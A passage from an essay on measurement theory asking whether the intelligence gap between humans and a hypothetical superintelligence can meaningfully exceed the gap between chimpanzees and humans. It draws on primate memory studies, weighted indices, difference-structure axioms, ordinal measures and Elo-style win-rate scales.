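The best-known evidence that chimpanzees and humans might be an unranked pair comes from Kyoto University. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) compared chimpanzees with university students on a memory test. The chimpanzees had already learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the test, five numerals appeared in random places for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest exposure is too brief for the subject to look around the screen.

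The nine students ordered the squares correctly about 80 percent of the time after a 650-millisecond exposure and about 40 percent after 210 milliseconds, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu matched them at the longest exposure and was still right about 79 percent of the time at the shortest. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

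Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, objected that Ayumu had also practised the task for many sessions before his final scores. They gave two people practice, and both matched his accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, trained two students, who then substantially outperformed him. Matsuzawa held to his view, saying that a chimpanzee can do the task immediately and that it was just "one thing" at which chimpanzees are better (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014).

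The two sides are partly comparing different abilities. One is what a subject can do at the first attempt, and the other is what a subject can do after practice. Ayumu performed well from his first session with the timed version, but he had already learned an untimed one. The results from four trained people refute the claim that humans cannot do what he did, but they don't show how a typical person would compare with a typical chimpanzee after equal training.

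Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, doubt that Ayumu's feat involves working memory, since it may depend on a fleeting visual image. They estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, against about seven for human adults, and perform like children of four or five. In one experiment they cite, a peanut floated out of reach in a narrow tube, and 5 of 21 chimpanzees raised it by spitting in more water. Among children, who had a pitcher to pour from, 17 percent of four-year-olds, 50 percent of six-year-olds and 75 percent of eight-year-olds succeeded.

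Matching chimpanzees to children of a certain age would put both species in a single order, but the matching age varies with the task. In one experiment that Read and colleagues describe, 105 German toddlers with an average age of two and a half outperformed 106 chimpanzees on social tasks but not on physical ones.

None of this firmly establishes that chimpanzees have an advantage over practised adults, and it covers only the tasks that researchers have thought to set. A commenter on the forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* would bet that a chimpanzee could beat an athletic man at choosing a path through the trees. That is a guess, but a single ability of this kind would leave the two species unranked under the Strong Pareto Rule.

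### Strange intelligence

AI systems are clearer examples, because they combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the typical human pattern "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They see no principled way to list and weigh the possible goals and environments, because there are so many and they vary so much. Someone could sort tasks into types, weight the types and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there would always be another, about equally plausible model that gives a very different result.

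Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument depends on how closely abilities go together. If every mind that was good at one task was equally good at the others, the weights given to each task would hardly matter. IQ tests may benefit from such a pattern among humans, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect it in other species or in machines. Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, similarly calls intelligence a conglomerate of behavioural features and sees no gold standard for it among animals.

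The forum post applies this argument to pictures like Yudkowsky's line. Its author had asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401, although the model could write computer code and use dozens of languages. One commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 managed the 269 words. The author also withdrew a claim that Gemini could not finish a Pokémon game. Another commenter expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would describe the broad trend well enough. The author still thought the line was the wrong picture.

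Individual failures are weak evidence that machines will always have such weak spots. The gap claim is also about a superintelligence, not today's systems, and a superintelligence by definition ranks above humans on nearly every ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system will arrive, because they expect machines to keep some weak spots as long as their architecture differs from ours. If they are right, there will be no superintelligence for the gap claim to describe, whatever scale is used.

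*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts most of the argument. It agrees that intelligence is not one number and cites Ernest Davis as a critic who has made the point. But it replies that animal intelligence is not one number either, and humans have still reached the moon and far outclass chimpanzees. It argues that a similar qualitative gap could open between humans and machines.

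This reply defends the ranking well. People can agree that humans are ahead of chimpanzees without agreeing on a formula, so long as every reasonable formula puts humans ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". But the reply doesn't compare the sizes of the two gaps it describes. Even if both are obvious, the lower one could be larger.

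### Two abilities and two weightings

The usual way to get a single number from several abilities is a weighted index:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is a mind's score on the first ability, w₁ is the weight of that ability, and so on. Since the index is a number, it ranks all minds completely and transitively, but people can still disagree about which weights to use.

Suppose there are only two abilities, calculation and language, and we can measure both on interval scales. In the invented scores below, humans are far ahead of chimpanzees in language but only a little ahead in calculation, while a machine is far ahead of humans in calculation but only a little ahead in language.

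| | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Language | 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Index with weights ¾ and ¼ | 1 | 3.75 | 11.5 | 2.75 | 7.75 |
| Index with weights ¼ and ¾ | 1 | 7.25 | 10.5 | 6.25 | 3.25 |

The gap claim, that the upper gap is larger, is true only when calculation gets more than 7/16 of the weight, or about 44 percent, and language gets the rest. The order of the three minds is the same under every positive weighting, because the machine beats the human and the human beats the chimpanzee on both abilities. People who agree about the ranking and every score can therefore disagree about which gap is larger if they weight the abilities differently.

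Philosophers disagree about what to say when several weightings are equally reasonable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, discuss two people, one with a stronger heart and the other with stronger muscles and bones. Some philosophers conclude that neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one of them is at least as healthy as the other, but that it is vague which. On their view, the claim about gaps in the example would be vague if both weightings were reasonable. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, there is no overall amount of intelligence, so there are no gaps in it to compare. Either way, nobody could simply assert that the upper gap is larger unless every reasonable weighting made it so.

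### Gaps that survive every weighting

For some sets of scores, the weights do not matter. For each ability, subtract the lower gap from the upper gap and call the result e:

e = (S − H) − (H − C).

In the example, e is 9 for calculation and −7 for language. On the index, the upper gap minus the lower gap equals

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

The claim that the upper gap is larger holds for every choice of positive weights exactly when the upper gap is at least as large as the lower on every ability and larger on at least one. In that case, the weighted sum of the differences is positive whatever the weights. If the upper gap is smaller on even one ability, a large enough weight on that ability makes the claim false.

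This condition is not enough for abilities at which chimpanzees beat humans. Suppose we take Ayumu's 79 percent and the untrained students' 40 percent at face value, and a machine scores 20 percent. Then S − H is −20 and H − C is −39, so e is positive, even though the machine is worse than the students and the students are worse than Ayumu. We can rule this out by also requiring humans to do at least as well as chimpanzees on each ability. The practice objection therefore matters for the gap claim too. If it fails, a heavy enough weight on this one task would put chimpanzees above humans, leaving no lower gap to compare.

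A machine that ranks above humans on nearly every ability may still match or fall below them on one. Suppose that a machine takes 100 tests scored in comparable units, and that e is 1 on 99 of them and −7 on the last. The gap claim would be false only if the last ability had more than 14 times the weight of each of the others. A defender of the claim can argue that no sensible weighting is so lopsided. That argument requires some agreement about weights, but much less than choosing a single set would.

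The result also depends on adding the abilities up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention indices that lower a mind's score if it is incompetent at something important. The most extreme version gives each mind the score of its weakest ability. Suppose a chimpanzee, a human and a machine score 1, 10 and 20 on one ability and 10, 11 and 12 on another. The gap between human and machine is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human on the first ability and equal to it on the second, so the gap claim holds under every positive weighting. When each is scored by its weakest ability, however, they score 1, 10 and 12, and the gap between chimpanzee and human is 9 while the gap between human and machine is 2.

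### Choosing weights and choosing scales

The choice of weights is a separate problem from the scale type of each ability. Suppose each ability has its own interval scale. Changing the unit and zero of one scale multiplies that ability's e by a positive number, so the sign of e stays the same. Checking whether the gap claim holds under every weighting therefore does not require deciding how many points of calculation are worth one point of language.

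An index that combines scores for several abilities needs weights chosen for the units of each score. If a tester starts to report calculation in tenths of a point, every calculation score becomes ten times as large, so the tester has to divide its weight by ten to keep the same index. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units.

Hedden and Nebel use a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya to examine how far this difficulty reaches. Suppose that the abilities fall into two or more groups, that scores in different groups are not comparable, and that each group has an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. Ideally, a rule would always give a complete and transitive ranking, place a mind that is better on every ability above its rival, not react abruptly to tiny changes in scores, and give the same ranking when scores are replaced with equivalent ones.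 Any rule that meets these conditions, and two more that make the ranking of any two minds depend only on their own scores, must ignore every group but one. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits the ways scores can be combined. One way out is to adjust a weight along with its unit, as the tester does. The index then ranks minds as before, even though the rule applied to the raw numbers has changed.

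If the abilities have only ordinal scales, no choice of weights can establish the gap claim. Suppose that the chimpanzee, the human and the machine score 1, 3 and 6 on every ability. The upper gap, between machine and human, is 3 and the lower gap, between human and chimpanzee, is 2, so the gap claim is true under every positive weighting. Taking the square root of each score preserves the order but changes the scores to 1, about 1.73 and about 2.45. The upper gap is then about 0.72 and the lower about 0.73, so the claim is false under every positive weighting. The ranking of the three minds is the same in all these cases, because it requires only that the machine do better than the human, and the human better than the chimpanzee, on each ability.

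## What it takes to compare differences directly

Anyone who defends the gap claim needs a scale that does more than rank things. Length is the standard example of how people construct such a scale.

### Rods laid end to end

To find the longer of two rods, a person lays them side by side with one pair of ends level and sees which rod sticks out. To combine them, the person lays them end to end in a straight line. Write a ≿ b for "a is at least as long as b" and a ∘ b for the combination of a and b. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, trace the modern theory of such quantities to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz (1887) and the mathematician Otto Hölder (1901). The theory looks for a function f that gives every rod a positive number, so that

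f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b, and f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

Such a function exists only if the rods behave in certain ways. The order and grouping in which someone joins rods must not affect their combined length. If a is at least as long as b, then a with c attached must be at least as long as b with c attached. A rod joined to a copy of itself must be longer than the rod alone. Anyone with a set of rods can check these conditions. Two others guarantee that the set is rich enough. Whenever a is longer than b, there must be a rod c so short that b and c together are still shorter than a. And enough copies of any rod, joined end to end, must be at least as long as any other rod. This is called the Archimedean condition.

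If rods meet all these conditions, a function f exists for them and the only free choice is the unit, so length has a ratio scale. A row of equal copies, such as the centimetres marked on a ruler, is called a standard sequence. If 7 copies of a pencil don't reach the edge of a table and 8 go past it, the table is between 7 and 8 pencils long. Using a shorter rod narrows the range.

Nobody knows how to do this with minds. Mari remarks in *Measurement* that two people's intelligences do not add up to the intelligence of the pair. Nor do ten chimpanzees add up to a human. People can put minds together in a team, but teams do not meet the conditions that rods meet. Two copies of a mind that knows the answer do no better than one, and no number of chimpanzees will solve an algebra problem. Ten chimpanzees may well carry more fruit than a person, but that compares their carrying capacity, not their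 intelligence.

A ratio scale does not require simple addition, however. Luce and Suppes report an unexpected result by the mathematical psychologists Michael Cohen and Louis Narens, who obtained a ratio scale without the condition that grouping doesn't matter. Teams of minds have a more basic problem, since two copies of a mind do not always beat one, and adding copies often never brings a team up to the next level. A way of combining things can also measure something other than the intended quantity. Playing two sounds together adds their physical intensities, which correspond poorly to how loud people find them. Joining two brains might likewise add only their neuron counts.

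### The British committee

The British Association's committee on sensation, chaired by the physicist Allan Ferguson, argued over the same obstacle and published its final report in 1940. The dispute went back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 tried to measure sensations by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can detect. E. H. Weber had found that the smallest noticeable change is roughly a fixed fraction of the stimulus. For example, someone who can barely tell 29 drams from 30 can also barely tell 29 ounces from 30. Each noticeable step therefore multiplies the stimulus by the same factor. If every step adds the same amount of sensation, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

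The weak point is the assumption that the steps are equal. Fechner treated them like centimetre marks, but Luce and Suppes point out that he offered no evidence for this. The step between two faint lights and the step between two bright ones are both just noticeable, but they may not be equal differences in brightness.

Some critics went further and denied that sensations have sizes. The psychologist Carl Stumpf argued that one sensation can't be a multiple of another, because we would then be able to subtract the smaller from the larger and feel what was left. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson parodied this argument by saying that one mountain can't be twice as high as another because nobody can subtract the lower mountain and climb the remainder. His parody helps the claim about intelligence gaps, because the difference between two minds need not be a mind, just as the difference between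 two heights need not be a mountain.

Norman Campbell, a physicist who had turned to the philosophy of physics, had a more careful argument. In Luce and Suppes's summary, he argued that measurement needs some form of quantification that experiments can support or refute, that the only known form is an operation of combining things that obeys axioms like those for rods, and that psychology has no such operation. Campbell did allow for derived measurement, which calculates one quantity from others. Joining two blocks of iron does not double their density, but physicists can calculate density by dividing mass by volume. The committee concluded, in Mari's summary, that a measurable property must either add up as length does or depend on properties that do.

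The physicists on the committee accepted all three propositions. The psychologists accepted the third but had doubts about the other two. Stevens, with his broad definition of measurement, rejected the first. Later theorists, including Luce and Suppes, agreed with Campbell that numbers need a basis in observation and that psychology generally lacks an operation like joining rods. They rejected only the second, by finding other observations that lead to scales.

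### Gaps as the basic observation

One such observation, a comparison of two pairs of shades of grey, fits the gap claim exactly. The psychologist Edward Titchener argued that a sensation, like the highest point of a mountain, has no size of its own, and that we measure the distance between two points. People can arrange shades from light to dark in steps that look equal by comparing the difference within one pair to the difference within another.

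Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, turned this idea into a system of eleven axioms for strength of preference, which economists call utility. The first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, gives a shorter system for what it calls an algebraic difference structure. Here ab ≿ cd means that a exceeds b by at least as much as c exceeds d, ab ~ cd means that the two gaps are equal, and ab ≻ cd means that the first is larger. In this notation the gap claim is SH ≻ HC. The axioms are as follows.

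| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ab ≿ cd or cd ≿ ab; if ab ≿ cd and cd ≿ ef, then ab ≿ ef | Comparisons of gaps are complete and transitive |
| Reversal | If ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba | Turning both gaps upside down reverses the comparison |
| Monotonicity | If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′ | Joining larger gaps gives a larger gap |
| Solvability | If ab ≿ cd ≿ aa, then some d′ and d″ satisfy ad′ ~ cd ~ d″b | A copy of the smaller gap fits inside the larger one, starting from either end |
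| Archimedean condition | Every strictly bounded standard sequence is finite | Equal steps that stay within fixed limits must come to an end |

The theorem is that if the comparisons obey these axioms, there is a function φ that gives each object a number such that

ab ≿ cd exactly when φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d).

Any other function that does the same has the form αφ + β, with α > 0, so φ is an interval scale. The proof doesn't require joining two objects. Suppes and Winet prove a similar theorem by halving one gap repeatedly and counting how many of the pieces fit into each of the other gaps.

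For example, take six minds in ascending order, C, X, H, Y, Z and S, and suppose that an observer finds all five gaps between neighbours equal. The gaps HC and ZH each consist of two of these, so by monotonicity they are equal. Since S is above Z, SH is larger than ZH and therefore larger than HC, so the gap claim is true. If we give C the score 0 and X the score 1, the rest must be 2, 3, 4 and 5. We could also use 10, 13, 16, 19, 22 and 25, and in both cases SH is one and a half times HC. Squaring the first set of scores gives 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. This keeps the order but makes the gaps between neighbours 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so squaring is not admissible because the observer found those gaps equal.

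The equal spacing in this example follows from solvability. In any finite set that satisfies the axiom, a copy of the smallest gap between neighbours must fit into every other gap between neighbours, starting from the lower end, and some object must mark where the copy stops. There are no objects between neighbours, so the copy must fill the whole gap, and all the gaps are equal. The three minds C, H and S therefore satisfy solvability on their own only if their two gaps are equal, which would make the gap claim false. If the claim is true, the axiom requires another mind that exceeds humans by exactly as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. Suppes and Winet's stricter system requires a midpoint between any two objects, which no finite set of unequal items provides.

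It might seem easier to drop solvability, since it requires objects that may not exist. But the three axioms above it in the table are too weak by themselves. Suppose an observer ranks the gaps among C, X, H and S, from largest to smallest, as SC, HC, SX, HX, SH, XC. This ranking satisfies weak order, reversal and monotonicity, and yet no scores can represent it. For any four numbers,

(S − X) − (H − C) = (S − H) − (X − C),

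because the stretch from X to H belongs to both of the longer gaps and cancels. The observer has made the left side negative and the right side positive. Rizza quotes a similar warning from *Foundations of Measurement* about data on the joint effects of several factors. There, too, observations can pass all the separate tests when no set of numbers fits them. The way to check a finite set of observations is to write each comparison as an inequality and see whether the whole list has a solution.

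### What would count as a larger gap between minds

Ability tests do not supply direct comparisons of differences. Luce and Suppes leave these tests out of their survey because test makers state no axioms for their scores. Anyone who wants to use the theorem has to say what observation shows that one gap in intelligence is larger than another.

The most concrete proposal in Suppes and Winet uses household appliances. A woman who owns none of six appliances of about equal price receives two of them, a toaster and a floor waxer. She may then trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Presumably she makes the trade that improves her position more, so her choice shows which of the two differences in preference is larger without any numbers.

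The same procedure can test a version of the gap claim. Suppose an employer has two assistants, one at the level of a chimpanzee and one at the level of a human, and can upgrade one of them by a single level. Upgrading the chimpanzee gives her two human-level assistants, while upgrading the human gives her a chimpanzee and a superintelligence. Let C, H and S be the values to her of a chimpanzee-level, a human-level and a superintelligent assistant. She prefers the second pair exactly when S + C > 2H, which is the gap claim rewritten without subtraction.

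This works only if the value of one assistant doesn't depend on the other. Suppes and Winet set the same condition for appliances, which must neither complement nor compete with each other. Minds are unlikely to meet it. Two humans can divide a job between them, while a superintelligence might leave nothing for the chimpanzee to do. In that case the employer is in effect comparing one superintelligence with two humans.

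A second scheme avoids the problem by giving her only one assistant. She chooses between a human for certain and a coin toss that yields a chimpanzee or a superintelligence. If only the average value matters to her, she takes the toss exactly when the upper gap is larger. But a cautious employer might refuse the toss because she dislikes risk. Suppes and Winet note that liking or disliking gambling causes the same sort of trouble here as complementary goods do in the trading scheme. Their third idea is to ask how much money she would pay for each upgrade. This doesn't assume that equal amounts of money have equal value to her, only that she would pay more for a larger gap.

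All three procedures can yield an interval scale, but that scale measures what minds are worth to the employer. A superintelligence may be worth little more to her than a human if she needs someone to sweep the floor, but vastly more if she needs a new antibiotic. Her choices are evidence about intelligence only if she values nothing else in an assistant.

A more direct approach is to ask judges which gap in intelligence looks larger, as experimenters do with shades of grey. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter in effect made this kind of judgment, and they disagreed. Judges can see all the shades of grey, but no one has observed a superintelligence. Contests may also provide evidence, because how often one player beats another may indicate the distance between them. Salamon's idea of design effort also allows a comparison, if the larger gap is defined as the one that takes more work to cross.

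The weak order axiom requires every pair of gaps to be comparable. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, many pairs would not be. The employer's comparisons could also form a cycle, which weak order rules out, if she attended to different abilities in different trades. Prices can violate the reversal axiom because many people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the price of going down a level need not match the price of going up.

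Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to test and perhaps the most informative. If the effort of building a human-level system depends on which kind of chimpanzee-level system the engineers start from, one step may take more effort than another when each is taken alone, but less after an earlier step. The efforts would then not combine as gaps must, and no scores could represent them as differences.

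Solvability is hardest to satisfy in the range between chimpanzees and humans, because no living species fills it and the extinct relatives of humans can't take tests. Children pass through many levels of ability, but Read and colleagues found that the age at which a child matches a chimpanzee depends on the task. The upper range is easier to fill because developers can build AI systems of many sizes, although a system that is midway in mathematics may not be midway in anything else. Suppes and Winet admit that six appliances can't satisfy their axioms either, but they presume that larger sets of items would come successively closer. A long series of minds might also come closer.

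### Scales between ordinal and interval

A ranking of gaps can be useful even when it includes too few comparisons to determine an interval scale. Around 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the term "ordered metric" for scales that rank objects and at least some of the distances between them. The scores 1, 1.5 and 3 that Suppes and Zinnes discuss form a small ordered metric scale, since they represent only the order of three objects and which of the two gaps between neighbors is larger.

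How well an ordered metric scale can test the gap claim depends on which gaps it ranks. Suppose that an intermediate mind X lies between C and H, and that only the three gaps between neighbours have been ranked. If XC is larger than SH, the claim is false, because HC is larger still. If SH is the largest of the three, the claim could be true or false. When the gaps from C up to S are 1, 1 and 3, SH is larger than HC (3 against 2), but when they are 2, 2 and 3, it is smaller (3 against 4). Adding more minds between C and H makes this problem worse, because SH then has to exceed the sum of many small gaps.

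Coombs also had a way to rank gaps without asking anyone to judge them. In his model, each person has an ideal point on the line and prefers whatever lies closer to it. If someone whose ideal is exactly human-level intelligence prefers the chimpanzee to the superintelligence, then C is closer to H than S is, and the gap claim is true. This inference assumes that only distance affects the choice, but a person might easily prefer the chimpanzee because a superintelligence is frightening.

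Larroulet Philippi's *On Measurement Scales* examines the middle ground in terms of what researchers believe about the steps of a scale. Someone with an interval scale is certain that the steps are equal, but it's much less clear what someone with an ordinal scale believes. Larroulet Philippi argues that the usual answer, that the person knows nothing about the steps, is hard to express in probabilities. Giving equal probability to every degree of inequality is itself a definite claim, and it would let a difference in averages count as some evidence of a real difference. Under the standard rule, such averages are no evidence at all. To justify that rule, a researcher would have to be practically certain that the steps are wildly unequal, a strong belief that needs its own support.

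An alternative is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of one. A researcher with an ordinal scale then cannot rule out any degree of inequality between its steps, while one with an interval scale has ruled out every degree except zero. Either way, the two types are opposite ends of a continuum. Larroulet Philippi thinks that most real scales lie between them, including the Mohs hardness scale, the textbook example of an ordinal scale. Friedrich Mohs believed that its steps were fairly similar apart from the last one, from corundum to diamond, and later measurements largely supported this.

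Larroulet Philippi gives the example of a scale whose scores may be replaced only by an increasing function that never gets steeper, such as the square root. Every such change shrinks the upper part of the scale relative to the lower. If the upper gap is no larger than the lower on one version of this scale, it stays that way on all versions derived from it, but an upper gap that is larger may not stay larger. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 4 make the upper gap twice the lower, but replacing each score x by −1/x gives −1, −0.5 and −0.25, which makes it half the lower. If the only permitted functions are those that never get flatter, the reverse holds, and an upper gap that is larger stays larger. A defender of the gap claim could therefore settle the matter without an interval scale by showing that a test, if anything, understates the higher steps.

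Rizza objects to the suggestion that measurement theory forbids such scales. Narens and the mathematician Theodore Alper did prove that very few types of scale are possible, but their theorem assumes, among other things, that a scale covers a continuum and that every permitted change can be undone. The scale above permits taking a square root but not squaring the result, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Rizza adds that measurement theorists have themselves studied such one-way changes. He also thinks researchers' beliefs about the steps need to be constrained by a mathematical model, because assumptions that look harmless separately can conflict. The disagreement matters little to the gap claim, since on both views a defender must still produce evidence about how unequal the steps between minds can be.

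### When small steps never reach the next level

The Archimedean condition differs from the other axioms because no finite set of observations can refute it. Luce and Suppes describe it as not directly testable. It matters for claims about all possible minds, where a series of steps might go on forever.

Suppose we rank minds first by whether they have language and then, among minds alike in this respect, by how many items they can hold in memory. A mind without language then ranks below every mind with language, however many items it can hold. Raising its memory from 2 items to 3, then to 4, and so on, moves it up in equal steps, but it never reaches the lowest mind with language.

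Real numbers can still represent the order of these minds. One way is to score each mind m/(1 + m), which is always less than 1, and add 1 if it has language. But minds without language that can hold 1, 2 and 3 items then score 0.5, about 0.67 and 0.75, so equal steps of memory produce smaller and smaller differences. An interval scale must give equal steps the same positive difference, so with enough steps the score of a mind without language would pass any limit, including the score of a mind with language. These gaps therefore have no interval scale.

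People who describe the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a difference in kind may mean that an ability such as language outranks any amount of the abilities the two species share. If they are right, and a superintelligence would have the same kinds of ability as humans but more speed and memory, then the gap between humans and the superintelligence is smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans, even if the machine is a billion times faster. If it would also have a new capacity that ranks above language, the gap between humans and the superintelligence is larger. Either conclusion follows without any numbers, but both depend on letting one ability outrank any amount of another, which is an extreme choice of weights.

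In other cases, real numbers cannot represent even the order. According to Luce and Narens (1981), they can do so exactly when the objects form a total order with a finite or countable dense subset, which means roughly that a list of objects, possibly endless, is enough to separate all the others. Rizza gives an ordering that fails this condition. Applied to minds, it would rank them first by an ability that varies continuously and break ties by a yes-or-no trait. Every level of the ability would then have two minds with nothing between them, and each pair would need its own separate stretch of the number line. Every stretch contains a fraction, but there are only as many fractions as counting numbers, which is fewer than the levels on a continuum. No real population of minds is large enough for this to happen.

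In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the mathematician Samuel Alexander argues that measuring machine intelligence with the usual kinds of numbers introduces an unjustified assumption. Suppose that each agent in an endless series is significantly more intelligent than the one before. If we measure intelligence in whole numbers, or in real numbers with every step at least 1, the series must eventually overtake any given agent. Alexander says this follows only from the properties of the numbers. As a counterexample, he imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better agents but chooses to keep every one of them less intelligent than itself. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence, in which each AI builds a successor that is smarter by at least δ, relies on the assumption that Alexander rejects.

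Alexander uses ordinal numbers instead, which continue beyond the counting numbers. The smallest ordinal greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2. A computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing, such as "End", stands for 0, and a program that prints other such programs stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. The program that prints "End", then a program that prints "End", then a program that prints that one, and so on forever, stands for ω. Spotting the pattern and jumping past it takes some creativity, and Alexander conjectures that each further jump takes more intelligence than the last.

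His agents are ideal machines that have an eternity to list what they know. They draw every logical conclusion from their knowledge and never believe anything false. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows that some program is a valid notation. On this measure, a sequence of agents at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on can continue forever without reaching level ω.

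Alexander uses the measure only to rank agents, but ordinals also allow a kind of gap, which is the ordinal you add to the lower level to reach the higher one. If C is at level 3 and H is at level ω, the gap between them is ω. If C were at level 10, the gap would still be ω, because an endless series is just as long without its first seven steps. This can't happen on an interval scale, where raising the lower of two scores must shrink the difference. With H at ω, the gap claim is false if S is at ω·2, because the two gaps are equal, and true if S is at ω·2 + 1.

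The measure does not usefully apply to real chimpanzees or people. To connect it with actual agents, Alexander imagines ordering them to state only facts in a certain formal language and then cutting off their senses. He says little can be said about agents that fall silent or disobey, which would include chimpanzees. He also grants that intelligence is probably not a total order, and compares his measure with IQ in that respect.

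Alexander's main theorem creates a further difficulty for the gap claim. If one agent knows another's code and knows that the other believes only truths, the first is more intelligent on this measure, because it can work out an ordinal beyond every ordinal the other knows. A superintelligence that a single human had designed and fully verified would therefore rank below its designer, so S would be less than H. Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, though he notes that the result could be avoided if two designers each kept part of the code secret. More simply, the theorem does not apply if the designers do not know whether their creation believes only truths, as is usual when developers train AI systems on data.

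## Gaps measured by who beats whom

Contests can be used to compare two gaps without anyone judging their sizes. If S beats H in 90 percent of their games and H beats C in 60 percent of theirs, it is natural to call the gap between S and H larger. The gap claim then means that S beats H more often than H beats C. But win rates measure distances only if the distance from C to H plus the distance from H to S equals the distance from C to S.

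### From win rates to distances

The method began with judgments rather than games. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered an observer who compares the same two samples of handwriting many times and does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone, an American psychologist, supposed that the excellence the observer sees in each sample varies from one occasion to the next, and he spaced his scale so that this variation follows a normal curve. The sample that looks better at the moment wins. If a and b are the average positions of two samples, his law is

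a − b = x √(σa² + σb² − 2rσaσb).

Here σa and σb are the spreads of the two variations, and r is the correlation between them. The number x is z(p) from the IQ formula, where p is the first sample's win rate. In the simplest case, every sample has the same spread and r is zero. The distance is then about 1.41x in units of that spread, so a sample that wins 76 percent of the comparisons is one unit above its rival.

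Chess players use a similar scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It rests on what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength and makes the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times for every loss, or 75 percent of the time. Elo ratings are logarithms of these strengths, stretched so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

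P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives a 64 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 800 points gives 99 percent. In chess, P also includes draws, which count as half a win. Test theorists use the same formula with a test question in place of one of the players.

Odds multiply under this formula, so log-odds add. If one player beats a second at odds of 3 to 1, and the second beats a third at 2 to 1, the first should beat the third at 6 to 1. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) call this the additive assumption in *On the Limitations of Elo*. If it holds, the ratings form an interval scale. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, and the 400 in the formula is a convention.

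The sizes of gaps depend on whether we use Thurstone's normal curve or Elo's curve. Suppose H beats C 75 percent of the time and S beats H 99.9 percent of the time. The gap between S and H is then about 4.6 times the gap between H and C on Thurstone's curve, and about 6.3 times on Elo's. Both curves make the gap between S and H larger, as would any curve on which a greater distance always means a higher win rate.

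Even that depends on an assumption about spreads. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes three samples whose spreads grow by half at each step. Each sample is above the next lower one by a distance equal to the lower one's spread. The second distance is therefore one and a half times the first, yet the better sample wins 71 percent of the time in both cases. An analyst who assumed equal spreads would call the distances equal. Comparing the best and worst samples directly could reveal the mistake, since the best should win 87 percent of the time if the spreads are equal and 84.5 percent if they grow. Detecting so small a difference reliably would take more than a thousand comparisons.

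### A test that win rates can fail

The economist Gerard Debreu worked out when win rates fit some difference scale, whatever curve connects distances to chances. His paper *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) is about people who choose between pairs of options and do not always choose the same way, but the mathematics applies equally to players. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives the theorem as follows. Two conditions guarantee that there are numbers u for which

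P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The main one is the quadruple condition, which says that for any four players

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

Here are two imaginary leagues. The entries are the percentage of games that the first player wins.

| Match | First league | Second league |
|---|---|---|
| Ann against Ben | 70 | 70 |
| Ben against Cara | 60 | 60 |
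| Cara against Dan | 60 | 60 |
| Ann against Cara | 78 | 72 |
| Ben against Dan | 69 | 80 |
| Ann against Dan | 84 | 84 |

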